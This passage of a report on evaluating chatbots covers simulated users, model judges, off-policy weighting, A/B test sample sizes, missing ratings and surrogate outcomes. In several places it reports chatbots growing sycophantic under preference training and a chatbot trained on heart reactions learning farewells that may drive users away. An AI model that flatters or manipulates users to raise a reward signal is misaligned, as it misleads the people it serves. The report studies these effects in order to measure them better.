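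Simulated users also behave differently from people during a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators also often gave all the necessary details at once. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. A chatbot that handles confused or impatient users badly could therefore pass a simulated test.

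For a developer worried about sycophancy, the most relevant difference between real and simulated users is how sycophancy changes over a conversation. In the human conversations that Kirk and colleagues studied, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to precede a more sycophantic reply, and vice versa, so each side encouraged the other. The simulated users were much more sycophantic than people from the start, but the models responded by becoming less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss an escalation that happens with real users.

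Judges that only read the conversation can also be too generous. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as their participants, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher than they did on how human it seemed and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, on scales with at most five options. If this gap were constant, it would cancel out when comparing versions, but it would make an absolute standard such as "at least 4 out of 5" too easy to meet.

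Agreement between model judges and human annotators doesn't show that either is right about users. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, a 2026 study of paired dialogues, annotators chose the more satisfying system by guessing which one a user would prefer. Two model judges matched the annotators' choices 59% of the time, while annotators matched one another only 47% of the time.

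Bodhwani and colleagues show that raters can agree on how satisfying a conversation was even when their ratings don't reflect whether it succeeded. Three annotators rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction, and two model judges agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with one another. Yet 57.5% of the conversations that the annotators rated as satisfying had failed the customer's task, the same as the failure rate for the whole sample. When a judge had access to the agent's actions and the customer's goal, only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% overall.

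The automatic record of success can be disputed. Zhou and colleagues found that in a related benchmark, the people who had played the customers thought 71% of the conversations marked as failures had succeeded. Some of these people may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong booking, but some of the benchmark's answers may also have been wrong. Open-domain chat usually has no such record, so a developer can't correct a judge by showing it one.

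Better simulators may narrow these gaps. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators predicted the ratings in the *SimulatorArena* conversations better than models that had only received instructions. However, four other specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested resembled people less than the best general models did. Zhou and colleagues advise comparing many versions in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. The evidence so far comes from paid participants and annotators, so a developer still has to check the simulation against the chatbot's own users.

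### Use recorded conversations only where they cover the new replies

Off-policy evaluation uses real user scores, which simulated users can't supply. Importance weighting, the method from the MILABOT section, works only if the old policy used the new policy's favoured replies often enough for their scores to be reliable.

The *effective sample size* shows how much information remains after weighting:

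effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights.

In the earlier example with 80 jokes and 20 facts, the weights were 0.5 and 3. The 100 weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 200, so the effective sample size is 100²/200, or about 50 conversations. Over ten turns with the same ratios, a full correction would halve the effective sample size at every turn, reducing it to 1/1,024 of the original number of conversations. The 4,340 scored conversations behind MILABOT's reward model would then have an effective sample size of about four.

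The problem is worse for a chatbot that writes its own replies, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If the new policy makes each word 10% more likely, a 50-word reply gets a weight of 117.

A developer should first check that the average weight is close to 1 and then calculate the effective sample size. Neither figure measures how users would rate a reply that doesn't appear in the data. If 10% of the new policy's replies at some point in the conversation have no counterpart in the old data, their average score could be anywhere from 1 to 5, so the overall average could fall anywhere in a range 0.4 stars wide, even before sampling error. Off-policy estimates are therefore best for small changes in how often a chatbot uses replies already in the data. A language model newly trained with reinforcement learning needs to be rated by new users.

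### Run an A/B test on an outcome that was not the training signal

An A/B test can include replies that no one has seen before. A team that trained on a reaction could avoid the weakness of Meta's test of hearts by measuring retention instead of that reaction, or by sending a random sample of users a short survey a week later.

The choice of outcome can change which model wins. In the human part of their experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay favoured the same model 72% of the time. Participants' stated preferences and their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or most, agreed only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices among four models. A developer should therefore name the main outcome before the test. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one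 looks significant is 40%.

Ratings of a new version can also rise for reasons a developer may not want. Two of the four models in that experiment were trained on people's preferences, and participants rated them 4 to 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than the model they started from. These two models wrote longer replies and were more sycophantic, and participants tended to give higher ratings for both traits. Much of the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. Recording such traits alongside the ratings helps explain a gain, but it doesn't show whether people would still welcome the change after a month.

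### How many ratings the test needs

Two numbers describe how reliable a test is. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The *power* is the chance of detecting a difference that is really there, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at these levels, the number of ratings needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the difference to detect. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With the Alexa Prize's standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the formula gives these sample sizes:

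| True difference in stars | Ratings needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 200 |
| 0.30 | 390 |
| 0.20 | 880 |
| 0.10 | 3,530 |
| 0.05 | 14,130 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many scores. MILABOT's first experiment had about 200 scores per policy, so it could reliably detect only a difference slightly larger than the biggest one it found. At the sample size of about 1,800 given earlier in this report, a difference of 0.1 equals twice its standard error. A test of that size would still miss a true difference of 0.1 about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured difference smaller than 0.1 as larger.

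If users rate 20% of conversations, getting 3,530 completed ratings per version takes about 17,650 conversations per version. If some users rate repeatedly, the test needs more ratings, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar and each adds less information. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the test needs about 7,770 ratings per version.

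Rare reactions need much larger tests. If users give heart reactions to one in a thousand messages, a company would need about 1.6 million messages per version to detect a 10% rise, even if every message came from a different user. Han and colleagues had at least a million messages per version, which was enough to detect their 28% rise but less than ideal for their 9.7% rise.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that two versions are equally good. The developer should check whether the confidence interval excludes any loss large enough to matter. If none of n users experiences a rare harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For example, a trial with 3,000 users and no incidents is compatible with a rate of one incident per 1,000 users, which would affect many people after a full release.

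### Work out what the missing scores could change

For users who never rate, a developer can at least calculate the lowest and highest averages that their missing scores allow. Suppose 60% of users rate on a scale of 1 to 5, and their average is 3.2. If everyone else would have given a 1, the full average is

0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.32.

If everyone else would have given a 5, it is

0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.92.

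Without further assumptions, the average could be anywhere from 2.32 to 3.92 stars. The width of this range is the missing share of ratings times the length of the scale, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 stars, however many people take part. Both versions in an A/B test have this uncertainty, so comparing their ranges can almost never show which is better.

It is more useful to ask how different non-raters would have to be to erase a gain in ratings. Suppose the new version's recorded average is 0.1 stars higher and 40% of users in each group don't rate. The gain disappears if the average rating non-raters would have given falls 0.25 stars (0.1 ÷ 0.4) further below the raters' average under the new version than under the old one. If 80% don't rate, a shift of 0.125 stars erases it. Shifts of this size are plausible when one version has a noticeably lower share of raters.

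The best remedy is to collect some of the missing scores. If the developer contacted 200 randomly chosen non-raters from each group and all of them answered, the estimated average for each version's non-raters would have a standard error of about 0.11 stars. Non-raters make up 40% of users, so this contributes only 0.04 stars to the standard error of the version's overall average. Some people won't answer, but the bounds then apply to a much smaller group.

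### When a short-term measure can stand in for a later outcome

Developers can rarely wait six months before each decision to see whether people still use and value a chatbot. Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a *surrogate*. For example, medical researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that once a valid surrogate's value is known, the treatment must give no further information about the outcome. If early ratings are a valid surrogate for whether users stay with a chatbot, two users who gave the same early ratings are equally likely to stay, whichever version they used.

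A single measure rarely meets this criterion. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. A chatbot developer would proceed as follows:

1. In data on past users, fit a model that predicts six-month retention from first-week measures, such as days of use and average rating.
2. Run a one-week A/B test and use the model to predict retention for every user in it.
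3. Subtract the old version's average prediction from the new version's.

Suppose the model adds 4 percentage points to predicted retention for each extra day of use and 2 points for each extra star. If the new version adds 0.1 days and 0.2 stars, predicted retention rises by 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 points.

This estimate depends on three assumptions. First, users must be assigned to versions at random, or at random after adjusting for earlier differences between them. Second, the early measures together must meet Prentice's criterion. Third, the early measures must predict retention in the same way for past users as for those in the test. Random assignment satisfies only the first assumption. The second cannot be tested without a dataset that contains the version, the early measures and the later outcome together, and a developer who needs a surrogate usually lacks such a dataset.

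Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had followed participants for nine years. They treated one site, Riverside, as a new experiment with no long-term results and used three other sites to learn how to predict them. Using employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, they came close to the programme's true long-term effect. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have succeeded across many similar studies. A chatbot company could do the same, but its tests vary more than job-training sites do, so a surrogate that predicts the effect of faster replies may fail to predict the effect of a change in personality.

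### The surrogate paradox in a chatbot

A new version can raise the surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when a higher surrogate is associated with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The invented example below uses the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned when it trained on hearts, and supposes that they make some people leave for good.

| | Old version | New version |
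| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who give a heart | 10% | 20% |
| Retention among users who give a heart | 40% | 35% |
| Retention among other users | 20% | 15% |
| Retention predicted from hearts | 22% | 24% |
| Actual retention | 22% | 19% |

Under either version, people who give hearts are 20 percentage points more likely to stay than people who don't, and the new version doubles the number who give them. A surrogate index that uses only hearts therefore predicts that retention will rise by 2 points. But the farewells lower retention by 5 points in both groups, so it actually falls by 3.

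*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes under each version.
- The new version raises the surrogate across its whole range.
- Among users with the same surrogate value, the new version's outcomes are at least as good as the old one's.

Hearts meet the first two conditions in this example and fail the third. Star ratings can fail the second if the average rises while more people give one star. A developer can check the second condition immediately, but checking the third requires data on the later outcome.

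These conditions still matter when the correlation is stronger. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) traces the paradox to unmeasured factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For a companion chatbot, loneliness could be one such factor. Some users can also be harmed even when the average result is good. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes earlier work that bounds the share of people who have a worse outcome despite a favourable surrogate.

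### How often short tests point the wrong way

Early and late effects on online platforms usually have the same sign. Most of the experts in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe didn't consider sign reversals a common problem. They found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. At Netflix, launch decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months in 95% of 200 A/B tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that running more short tests was probably worth the loss in reliability. Much of the 95% agreement could be due to chance, because two decision rules that each approved a random 5% of changes would agree about 90% of the time.

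Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the exceptions, where early effects are more likely to reverse. When Facebook removed its penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had passed the comparison group's by three months. This is worrying for chatbots because flattery might follow the same course as clickbait if users enjoy it at first and later stop trusting the chatbot. None of these experiments tested a chatbot, so they justify running longer tests but not predicting the results.

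Effects on retention can also grow slowly. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If a chatbot's effect grew at that rate, a seven-day test would show only about 15% of it. Detecting an effect that small would take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

The developer can test changes to personality or to the reward itself by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months. Detecting a rise in retention from 10% to 11% takes about 14,700 users in each group, a small number for a large company. The same users can answer a survey at the end. The main difficulty is that the chatbot will have changed again by then, so the result may apply to a version the company no longer offers.
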